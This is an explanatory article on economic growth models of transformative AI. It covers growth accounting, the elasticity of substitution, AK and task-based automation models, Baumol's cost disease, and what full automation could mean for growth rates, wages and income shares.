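# Economic growth models of transformative AI and the growth records behind them

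## Growth rates, productivity and the question AI raises

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. It has been remarkably steady in the richest countries. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, for example, Jones calculates that output per person in the United States grew by 2.03 percent a year between 1870 and 2007. Economists try to explain such records with growth models, which are small systems of equations. A typical model calculates output from stocks of machines, workers and knowledge, then traces how those stocks change as people save, have children and do research.

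Economists have long suspected that artificial intelligence might upset the pattern. In their survey of the field, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) trace the idea back at least to Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960 that AI would soon replace all human labour. His timing was wrong, but economists have since worked through what full replacement would do to growth, and they disagree enormously. Most of their disagreement comes from a few assumptions, chiefly about how well machines can replace people and how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

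### Output and its sources

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is adjusted for changes in prices. Gross world product is the sum of every country's GDP. GDP per person is a rough measure of average income. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, so it does not rise merely because people work longer.

Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other things that people have made and use in production. It differs from labour in that an economy can use its output to make more capital, whereas in modern rich countries higher output does not lead people to have more children. Income from production goes either to workers or to the owners of capital. The fractions they receive are called the labour share and the capital share, or together the factor shares.

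Growth accounting splits output growth into a part explained by growth in inputs and a remainder. The explained part is the growth of capital plus the growth of labour, each weighted by its share of total cost. The remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technology.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), gives the figures for private businesses outside farming in 2025. Output grew 2.6 percent. Capital input grew 2.7 percent, and labour input, which combines hours with the make-up of the workforce, grew 1.1 percent. The published rates imply a weight of about 0.38 on capital and 0.62 on labour, so the sum runs:

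- Growth from inputs: 0.38 × 2.7 + 0.62 × 1.1 ≈ 1.7 percent
- Growth from TFP: 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9 percent

The Bureau's own figure for TFP growth is 0.8 percent, and the gap is due to rounding. Labour productivity grew 2.2 percent in the same year. More capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points of that, a more skilled workforce 0.4 and TFP 0.8. From 1987 to 2025, TFP growth averaged 0.9 percent a year.

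TFP is a residual and is easy to overinterpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists technology, efficiency gains, returns to scale and the movement of resources between uses among the influences on it. It also includes errors in measuring output or capital.

### How easily capital replaces labour

A production function is a formula that gives output, $Y$, for any quantities of capital, $K$, and labour, $L$. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, and competitive markets, in which each unit of an input is paid its marginal product, the extra output from adding one more unit. Under these two assumptions, wages and capital income add up to total output.

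The workhorse is the Cobb-Douglas function,

$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha},$$

where $A$ is TFP and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The capital share always equals $\alpha$, however much capital there is. With $\alpha$ at one-third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, because each new machine has fewer workers to run it. Capital still amplifies technology, though. If TFP grows at rate $g$ and people invest a constant fraction of output, output per person eventually grows at $g/(1-\alpha)$, so 1 percent of TFP growth becomes 1.5 percent. Growth accounting credits the extra half point to capital, even though better technology brought the investment about.

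Cobb-Douglas builds in one particular answer to the question of how easily capital replaces labour. The general measure is the elasticity of substitution, $\varepsilon$. Suppose the price of capital falls by 1 percent relative to the wage. If firms respond by raising the ratio of capital to labour by $\varepsilon$ percent, the elasticity is $\varepsilon$. At zero the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one alone are useless. At infinity firms simply buy whichever is cheaper. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function lets the modeller choose:

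$$Y = \left[a K^{\rho} + (1-a) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}.$$

Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which $\varepsilon$ equals 1 and $\rho$ equals 0. That may look like a technicality, but consider an economy that starts with output of 1 and a labour share of two-thirds, and then acquires a hundred times as much capital while its labour and technology stay the same:

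| Elasticity of substitution | Output afterwards | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 99.5% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.64 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 16 | 16.7% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 | 2.0% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output cannot exceed 1.5, however many machines are added. Labour is the scarce input, so it limits output and receives nearly all income. Economists call inputs gross complements when the elasticity is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1. With gross substitutes, capital can drive growth by itself, and its owners collect a growing share of income.

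Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in existing economies are below 1, according to Trammell and Korinek. In that case, lasting growth in output per person has to come from labour-augmenting technology, which has the same effect on output as adding workers. But those estimates come from economies whose capital is things like tractors, lathes and spreadsheets, so they provide little evidence about a machine that could do everything a worker does. Much of the disagreement among growth models is over whether AI would push the elasticity above 1.

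### Steady growth and accelerating growth

Because growth compounds, small differences in growth rates become large differences in income over time. At a growth rate of $g$ a year, income doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Income of 100 after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 135 |
| 5% | 14.2 | 208 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 814 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 5,119 |

Income that grows 2 percent a year rises by about a third over 15 years. At 30 percent a year it rises fifty-fold, which would take nearly two centuries at 2 percent.

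All four rows describe exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays the same. Linear growth adds a fixed amount each year, so its percentage rate falls. In hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the level. In the next table, all three start at 100 with a growth rate of 2 percent a year. The hyperbolic case has a growth rate proportional to the level, so it reaches 4 percent when output reaches 200.

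| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 10 | 120 | 122 | 125 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 150 | 164 | 200 | 4% |
| 40 | 180 | 221 | 500 | 10% |
| 45 | 190 | 244 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 49 | 198 | 264 | 5,000 | 100% |
| 50 | 200 | 269 | infinite | infinite |

For the first decade, the columns are so close that it would be hard to tell from noisy data which process was at work. They differ in their doubling times. Starting from year 0, the hyperbolic column first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after another 6.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit within 50 years.

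Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, give the general form. Let technology follow $\dot{A} = A^{1+\varphi}$, where the dot means change per unit of time, so that its growth rate is $A^{\varphi}$. If $\varphi$ is zero, growth is exponential. If $\varphi$ is positive, however slightly, $A$ passes every finite value before the date

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\varphi A_0^{\varphi}},$$

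which is 1 divided by the product of $\varphi$ and the starting growth rate. At a starting rate of 2 percent, a $\varphi$ of 1 puts that date 50 years away, as in the table, and a $\varphi$ of 0.25 puts it 200 years away. So whether the equation blows up depends only on the sign of $\varphi$, while the date depends heavily on its size.

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and although the curve described the past well, people had fewer children as countries grew richer, which weakened the feedback from population size to further growth. A hyperbolic forecast holds only while the feedback behind it continues, and something has to interrupt that feedback before the predicted date. Trammell and Korinek accept that physics rules out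 infinite output, but they treat the mathematical explosion as a guide to what growth might resemble for a while, until land, energy or some other limit binds.

### Transformative AI and two kinds of explosion

Transformative AI is AI that can do most or nearly all of the work people now do, with economic effects at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in the rewritten *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, instead reserve the term for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the term for AI that drives growth in gross world product to about 20 to 30 percent a year. Cotra's definition is useful for setting a forecasting target, but not for asking whether very capable AI would speed growth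 up that much, since it makes the answer true by definition.

"Explosive growth" causes more confusion, because forecasters and theorists use it for different things.

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product above 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a stricter definition, which requires gross world product in a year to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year, so a rebound from a war or a pandemic does not count.

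Theorists use "explosive growth" to mean accelerating growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) defines growth as explosive when it is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two degrees of explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. For example, a rate that starts at 2 percent and doubles every decade reaches 64 percent after 50 years but never becomes infinite. In a "Type II" explosion, output itself becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the hyperbolic column.

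An economy can meet one standard without meeting the other. A forecaster would call constant growth of 35 percent a year explosive, while a theorist would call it exponential. The hyperbolic economy in the table is explosive in the theorist's sense from the start, but it does not grow by 30 percent within a single year until its forty-seventh year. A proof that a model "explodes" therefore does not imply 30 percent growth by any particular date, unless the model's numbers also make the acceleration fast.

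### The Kaldor facts

Growth theory set out to explain steady rather than explosive growth, and in particular a list of regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor published in 1961. In the modern form given in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019), output per worker and capital per worker grow at steady rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the capital share show no trend. An economy with all these properties is on a balanced growth path. The last three are linked because the return on capital times the capital-output ratio equals the capital share. For the postwar United States, the trend return is about 11.1 percent and the trend ratio is about 2.89, which gives a capital share of 32 percent and leaves 68 percent for labour.

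Labour-augmenting technology lets a model reproduce the list when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Capital accumulates, and without better technology its share of income would shrink toward zero. If technology raises each worker's effectiveness as fast as capital per worker grows, neither input becomes relatively scarce and the income shares stay constant.

Kaldor's article contained no systematic evidence, and it concerned the world before 1950. Herrendorf and colleagues therefore checked the list against postwar data for the United States and Britain, two countries that avoided a long recovery from wartime destruction. They found that constant trends still describe most of the data reasonably well, with some slippage. Full automation of production would do far more damage. The simplest case makes machines and workers perfect substitutes, so that $Y = AK + BL$, where $A$ is now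 the output of one machine and $B$ the output of one worker. Machines can then build machines without waiting for anyone, and the facts fare as follows:

| Kaldor fact | Postwar US and Britain | Under full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of output per worker | Slower in both since the 1970s | Breaks: growth jumps, and keeps rising if machines improve |
| Steady growth of capital per worker | Slower in both since the 1970s | Breaks in the same way |
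| Steady return on capital | Holds | Holds if $A$ is constant; the return rises if machines improve |
| Steady capital-output ratio | Holds in the US; up in Britain, mainly because of house prices | Settles near $1/A$; falls if machines improve |
| Steady labour share | Down in the US since 1990; near its long-run level in Britain | Breaks: the share falls toward zero |

Trammell and Korinek single out steady growth and the steady labour share as the two patterns that would end. They also find that growth can be rapid while the labour share stays constant if machines replicate themselves but consumer goods still require labour under a Cobb-Douglas production function. They set this exception aside because it requires an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

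The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on growth is among the lowest published. He estimates that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, or about 0.7 percent to output over a decade, as discussed in the podcast *Will AI transform economic growth?*. At the other extreme, Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which fully automated software research, with only 5 percent automation in other sectors, drives output toward infinity within six years.

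## When machines can replace workers: growth through capital accumulation

The simplest way for AI to speed up growth is for machines to do the work of people while the economy uses its output to build more machines. This requires no new ideas once the AI exists. Whether it produces double-digit growth depends mainly on how much a machine costs compared with the value of what it makes in a year.

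### Why ordinary capital stops driving growth

The standard starting point is the model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956. People save a fraction $s$ of output and turn it into capital, while a fraction $\delta$ of the existing capital wears out each year (depreciation). Capital therefore grows at the rate

$$g_K = s\,\frac{Y}{K} - \delta.$$

Suppose people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and the economy has $3 of capital for every $1 of annual output, close to the American ratio. Capital then grows by 0.25/3 − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year.

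With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, this growth cannot last. If the capital share is one-third, 3.3 percent more capital brings only 1.1 percent more output, so output per unit of capital falls and the next year's growth is slower. Growth ends when saving only replaces the capital that wears out, which happens when the ratio of capital to output reaches $s/\delta$, or five. By then capital has slightly more than doubled and output has risen by 29 percent. Doubling the saving rate would eventually raise output by another 41 percent, but growth would then stop again, so lasting growth in Solow's model has to come from better technology.

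### Machines that can do every job

Now let capital do everything that workers do, as in the equation $Y = AK + BL$ from the previous section. As machines multiply, the workers' part becomes negligible and output approaches $Y = AK$. Economists call this an AK model. Output per unit of capital stays at $A$ instead of falling, so the growth rate is

$$g = sA - \delta.$$

With the same numbers as before, $A$ is one-third and growth is again 3.3 percent. This time it continues forever, but it is not much faster than the 2.6 percent that American businesses achieved in 2025. Although replacing every worker removes diminishing returns, machines are still expensive, and they cannot multiply quickly when each one takes three years to produce enough to cover its cost.

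| Assumptions | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Base case: $s$ = 25%, $A$ = 1/3, $\delta$ = 5% | 3.3% |
| Machines never wear out | 8.3% |
| Saving rate of 40% | 8.3% |
| Saving rate of 50% | 11.7% |
| Machines at half the price ($A$ = 2/3) | 11.7% |
| Machines at a third of the price ($A$ = 1) | 20% |
| A third of the price and a saving rate of 40% | 35% |
| A third of the price, but 30% wear out each year | −5% |

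A machine pays for itself in $1/A$ years, and growth at rate $g$ requires this payback time to be at most $s/(g+\delta)$. In the base case, 10 percent growth needs a payback time of 20 months, and 30 percent growth needs one under nine months. If machines last only about three years, as AI chips may, 30 percent growth needs a payback time of five months.

Machines could also keep improving. If $A$ rises by 1 percent a year, growth starts at 4.3 percent and increases without limit, but takes about 52 years to reach 10 percent. If $A$ rises by 10 percent a year, growth starts above 13 percent and passes 30 percent after about 11 years.

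Saving would also change. People who expect to be much richer may save less, but automation moves income from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. Trammell and Korinek show that when $A$ grows steadily, saving cannot fall fast enough to cancel the acceleration unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

In the 2026 *Annual Review of Economics* version of their review, Trammell and Korinek describe as robust the result that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate and cut the labour share. They are less sure about automating research alone, because production would still depend on workers and new ideas get harder to find. They are confident about production only if machines do not replicate too slowly, and the base case above does not meet that condition. So the direction of the effect is robust, but its size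 depends on the price of machines.

Full automation can begin while machines are still expensive, because rising wages will eventually make them worth building. In a model that Trammell and Korinek set out, with a capital share of one-third, a machine worker is worth building once it costs less than twice the capital per human worker. The United States has roughly $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, so the break-even price is about $850,000, though rapid growth requires a far lower price.

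### AI workers as a kind of capital

Erdil and Besiroglu tried to estimate that price in 2023. They treated an AI system that does one person's job as a worker that investors can buy. In their model, output is a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.7 on workers, human or digital, and investors divide their money between AI workers and other capital. If $c$ is the cost of one AI worker, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when

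$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000.$$

The estimate of $c$ is about $15,000 per worker. This was the price at the time of chips that could perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, a common figure for the computing done by a human brain. Without depreciation, the required saving rate is then 20 percent, which is ordinary for a Western country. If chips and other capital lose 30 percent of their value each year, the required rate doubles to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

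The result is very sensitive to cost. In the same model, growth before depreciation is $0.30 \times s \times (150{,}000/c)^{0.7}$. With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, that gives:

| Cost of one AI worker | What the money buys | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Computing, at the central estimate for the brain | 33% |
| $115,000 | The same, plus a $100,000 industrial robot | 4% |
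| $150,000 | Computing, at ten times the central estimate | 2.5% |

The robot matters much more than the computing. Erdil and Besiroglu mention $100,000 as a typical price for an industrial robot but leave it out of their main calculation. Many jobs need no robot, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Chips are getting cheaper too, halving in price roughly every two and a half years by their figures. Still, the case for 30 percent growth from accumulation alone is much stronger for office work than for an economy that also includes building houses and caring for the sick.

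The supply of computing has been growing fast enough. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, and that this capacity had been doubling every ten months. At that pace it would exceed the size of the American workforce in a little over three years. But doubling is easier from a small base, and spending on information-processing equipment is less than 2 percent of American GDP.

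Another worry is what all these workers would make. If the human population doubles, the new people consume the extra output. AI workers consume nothing in this model, so each existing person has to consume more. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares this to a pizzeria that keeps getting more productive until its customers are sick of pizza and want hamburgers, which take new ideas to make. Erdil and Besiroglu partly agree, but they answer that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply GDP many times over without any new products. That seems right for the first few doublings of output, but less convincing for the tenth, when output would be a thousand times larger.

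Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, badly behaved AI, slow automation, scarce inputs and a preference for human service. They judged each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. On regulation, for example, they point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers defeated both bans. Yet they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, given AI that can do nearly all work. Both judgments can hold, because nine obstacles that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth can together have a substantial chance of doing so. They may have given too little weight to the essential tasks that still need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks "weak links" and expects them to delay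 the large gains.

None of this had appeared in the economic data by September 2025, when Trammell and Korinek revised their review. Growth was not rising, and information technology was not taking over the capital stock.

### Land, energy and construction time

So far, machines have multiplied without running short of anything. In reality they need land, energy and minerals. Suppose one such input is fixed in quantity and earns a share $f$ of all income. In a fully automated economy,

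$$Y = Z K^{1-f} N^{f},$$

where $Z$ is TFP and $N$ is the fixed input. This is Solow's model again, with land in the place of labour. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so $g_Y = g_Z + (1-f)\,g_Y$, and therefore

$$g_Y = \frac{g_Z}{f}.$$

A fixed input thus restores diminishing returns, but slowly if the input is small. In the table, the second column gives long-run growth when TFP rises 1 percent a year. The last two columns describe a boom with no technological progress, in which capital initially grows 30 percent a year and 5 percent of it wears out annually.

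| Share of the fixed input | Long-run growth | Growth of capital by the time its rate halves | Years until the rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 73,000-fold | 53 |
| 10% | 10% | 270-fold | 27 |
| 20% | 5% | 16-fold | 13 |
| 67% (labour's share today) | 1.5% | 2.3-fold | 4 |

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that growth in the AK model eventually dies out if the exponent on capital is even slightly below 1. That is true, but with an exponent of 0.95, growth stays above half its initial rate for five decades. The objection is much stronger if the fixed input's share is 20 percent or more.

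Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek see no clear rise in that share. They conclude that full automation would raise long-run growth more than tenfold, from 1.5 percent to 20 percent in the table. But if machines start at the base-case price and the saving rate is 25 percent, growth starts at 4.2 percent and takes about 80 years to reach 10 percent. To get there sooner, the economy needs cheaper machines or faster technological progress.

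The resource share might not stay at 5 percent either, since Cobb-Douglas only assumes that it is constant. If the elasticity of substitution between resources and everything else were 0.5, output could never exceed 20 times its starting level, and resource owners would end up with nearly all income. Trammell and Korinek report that substituting for energy and other resources is often hard in the short term and much easier in the long term, so a very fast boom would be most exposed to this problem.

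According to Erdil and Besiroglu, towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. If output kept needing land and energy in today's proportions, growth of 30 percent a year would use up the land in 16 years and the energy in 26. The rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread at low concentrations, so their supply depends largely on having enough energy to mine and refine them. These rough limits allow 30 percent growth for a decade or two, but not for a century unless technology comes to use far less land and energy per unit of output.

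Construction time limits the speed of growth directly. If a machine takes $T$ years to build, the machines that start work this year came out of the smaller output of $T$ years ago, and the AK growth rate solves

$$(g+\delta)(1+g)^T = sA.$$

An economy that would grow 30 percent a year if construction were instant grows 23 percent if construction takes one year, just under 20 percent if it takes two and 14 percent if it takes five. In this simple case a two-year delay removes a third of the growth, though Erdil and Besiroglu describe the loss from investment delays as minor. They cite China as a precedent for rapid building. China sustained growth of around 10 percent and had single years near 15 percent, but explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did in its best years.

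### Why wages could rise or fall

A labour share that falls towards zero does not by itself make workers poorer, because the average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share. If output per worker rises twenty-fold while the labour share falls from two-thirds to one-fifteenth, the average wage doubles.

The effect on wages depends heavily on how easily machines can substitute for workers. In the earlier example of a hundredfold increase in capital, an elasticity of substitution of 2 cuts the labour share to 17 percent but quadruples the wage, because people still do some things relatively well and the abundant machines make that work more valuable. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers, the wage would not change.

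Wages can also fall. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors, one run entirely by robots and the other by people using equipment. When robots improve, investors move capital out of the equipment that makes people productive. With a capital share of one-third in the human sector, a 10 percent improvement in robots lowers the wage by about 5 percent, unless labour-augmenting technology offsets the loss.

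A fixed input such as land adds to the pressure on wages, since people and machines compete for it. When technology improves only the machines, the wage rises if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is below $1/f$, where $f$ is the land share, and falls if it is above. At a land share of 5 percent, the threshold is 20. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a condition of the same form. In its model, AI raises the wage when the elasticity is below $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary physical capital, and lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity is above 1. If $\alpha$ is one-third, any elasticity between 1 and 3 gives higher wages and a lower labour share.

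The path to full automation matters as well. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. Output in their model requires many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Machines can do about 61 percent of the tasks at the start, and the rest follow at different speeds:

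| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | Gone after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Gone after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many go quickly, but a long tail remains | Depends on further automation and investment | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

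Wages collapse before automation is complete because workers crowd into the few remaining human tasks while capital spreads over more and more automated ones. Once there is no more capital per automated task than labour per human task, workers no longer earn a premium for being scarce. New investment adds capital to each automated task, so wages depend on whether capital grows fast enough to keep up with automation. With these parameters and an endless supply of harder tasks, wages keep growing as long as machines take over no more than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Wage growth is fastest at 9 percent.

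The 18 percent growth of output calls for some caution. It assumes that machines produce half their cost and 10 percent of them wear out each year, and the saving formula in Korinek and Suh implies that households save 56 percent of output. If households saved 25 percent, the same machines would give growth of 2.5 percent. The total fall in wages, about 64 percent in Korinek and Suh's calibration, depends on how productive an unassisted worker is relative to a machine, not on saving. Trammell and Korinek point out that existing data cannot determine this relative productivity.

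*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that AGI cannot reduce total wages. In this model, computing power ("compute") can do any work at some cost, output eventually grows in line with compute, and a worker's pay can never exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Labour's share of income approaches zero. But workers could set up an AGI-free zone and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive market their total wages must be at least what they would earn there.

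The two results are compatible because they start from different economies. Before AGI, the workers in Restrepo use no compute, so they can recreate their old economy on their own. The workers in Korinek and Suh start with plenty of capital, and after automation they would have to outbid the robots' owners to keep it. If people in Korinek and Suh's model did every task without capital, they would earn exactly the wage they earn after full automation. Real workers also depend on equipment, buildings and land. Restrepo acknowledges that the guarantee fails if an AGI-free zone has to compete with the rest of the economy for other scarce resources.

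## Tasks that still need people, and how far they limit output

For a long time before machines can do every job, they may do some tasks almost for free and others not at all. Growth in that period depends on how essential those remaining tasks are to production. The main argument against an early growth explosion is a modern version of an old economic theory about what happens when productivity keeps rising in some kinds of work but not in others.

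### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs the same four musicians, playing for the same length of time, as it did when the composer wrote it. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because orchestras compete for workers with industries that keep getting more productive. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, as do teaching and nursing, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

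Baumol's cost disease also slows the growth of the whole economy. Suppose people always consume equal amounts of goods and care, and half the workforce initially produces each. Productivity rises 5 percent a year in goods but stays constant in care.

| Year | Workers in care | Output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 2.4% |
| 30 | 81% | 162 | 0.9% |
| 60 | 95% | 190 | 0.2% |
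| Eventually | 100% | 200 | 0% |

The factories improve as fast in year 60 as in year 0, but by then they employ only 5 percent of workers, so their progress adds little to overall growth. Overall growth is the average of growth in the two sectors, weighted by their shares of cost, and the share of the sector that isn't improving keeps rising. This happens whenever the elasticity of substitution between the sectors is below 1. If it were exactly 1, the shares would stay at one-half and growth at 2.4 percent forever.

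### Automation as a growing set of tasks

Jones (2025) describes AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, after textile looms, steam engines, electric power and computers. Aghion and colleagues built a growth model on this view. It divides production into tasks, and automation means that machines take over more of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a simple version:

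$$Y = Z\left[\beta\left(\frac{\psi_K K}{\beta}\right)^{\rho} + (1-\beta)\left(\frac{\psi_L L}{1-\beta}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of tasks that machines do, $\psi_K$ and $\psi_L$ are the amounts that a unit of capital and a worker can each produce at a task, $Z$ covers all other sources of productivity, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Machines replace people perfectly within an automated task, but $\sigma$ is below 1, so one task is a poor substitute for another. For example, a machine can fully replace a typist, but extra typing does little to make up for a shortage of nurses.

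When $\beta$ rises, capital spreads over more tasks and workers concentrate on fewer, as in Korinek and Suh's scenarios. The extra labour in each human task is what raises output once capital is plentiful. If machines take over a fraction $x$ of the remaining human tasks each year, labour-augmenting productivity grows at the rate

$$\frac{x}{1-\sigma}.$$

With $x$ at 1.7 percent and $\sigma$ at 0.3, growth is 2.4 percent a year. So steady automation could produce about the growth that rich countries have had, even if neither machines nor people got better at any task. Doubling $x$ would double the rate to 4.9 percent, if investment supplies enough machines. If the machines do not improve, long-run growth cannot exceed the AK rate from the previous section, $sA - \delta$, however fast automation proceeds.

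The model can also explain why income shares have been fairly stable during two centuries of automation. Better machines make the output of automated tasks cheaper, which lowers capital's share of income, while automating more tasks raises it. Jones and Tonetti credit Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu with showing that these two forces can cancel out, allowing balanced growth long before automation is complete.

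### What infinite productivity in some tasks would be worth

An extreme case gives a feel for how much the human tasks hold back output. Let AI make one group of tasks infinitely productive and leave the others as they are. Call the output of the first group $Y_1$ and that of the second $Y_2$, with weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$:

$$Y^{\rho} = \alpha_1 Y_1^{\rho} + \alpha_2 Y_2^{\rho}.$$

In competitive markets, each term's fraction of the total equals that group's share of costs. If the first group has a cost share of $s$, the second term is therefore $(1-s)Y^{\rho}$. Now let $Y_1$ go to infinity. Since $\rho$ is negative when $\sigma$ is below 1, the first term disappears and only the second remains. Solving for the new level of output gives

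$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}.$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and then to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They assume cognitive work earns half of all wages, or a third of GDP. The last column of the table adds a case their formula leaves out.

| $\sigma$ | Infinite software | Infinite cognitive work | The same, if replaced workers switch to physical work |
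|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +48% |
| 0.5 | +2.0% | +50% | +100% |
| 0.75 | +6.2% | +238% | +368% |

At an elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Infinitely productive cognitive work would raise it by 19 percent, which would add less than a percentage point to annual growth if the gain arrived over 20 years. If $\sigma$ were 1, either change would make output infinite.

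The formula holds the output of the other tasks constant, so it treats the office workers whom AI replaces as producing nothing afterwards. In the last column, they all move to physical work and do it as well as the people already there, which doubles the labour available for those tasks. That is optimistic, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician. But over a couple of decades many people would change jobs, and new workers would train for different ones. The 19 percent is therefore better read as a short-run figure than as the full value of automating cognitive work.

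The result also depends on cognitive labour's share of all inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another calculation by Charles Jones, in which AI replaces cognitive labour that makes up half of all inputs and GDP also rises by 19 percent. The larger share gives the same gain because the calculation fits a lower elasticity of 0.2. At 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

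Even automating nearly everything has a limited effect if the elasticity $\sigma$ is low. When 95 percent of the economy by cost becomes infinitely productive, output in the formula rises by a factor of 3.6 if $\sigma$ is 0.3, and by a factor of 20 if it is 0.5. Jones therefore expects growth to speed up only after AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

### How much past growth came from automation

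Jones and Tonetti try to discipline the theory with American data. They cover the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. With $s_K$ for the capital share and $g$ for growth rates, their model splits TFP growth as follows:

$$g_{TFP} = \underbrace{g_Z + g_{\psi_L}}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{s_K\,(g_{\psi_K} - g_{\psi_L})}_{\text{boost from machines}}.$$

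The growth equation has no term for the act of automating, because a firm hands a task to machines when people and machines cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at that moment. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving much faster than people do.

In private business, labour-augmenting productivity grew 2.3 percent a year. Machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, which at $\sigma$ = 0.3 accounts for 1.7/0.7, or 2.4 points, of that growth. This leaves −0.1 points for the baseline term. TFP grew 1.2 percent a year, so the boost from machines must account for about 1.3 points. Dividing by a capital share of 0.35 implies that machines' productivity at individual tasks grew about 3.6 points a year faster than people's, using unrounded figures.

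| Sector | TFP growth per year | Human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
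| Software | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds because Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour as the average human task. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. Long calculations were laborious for clerks but simple for computers, while folding laundry is easy for people and hard for machines.

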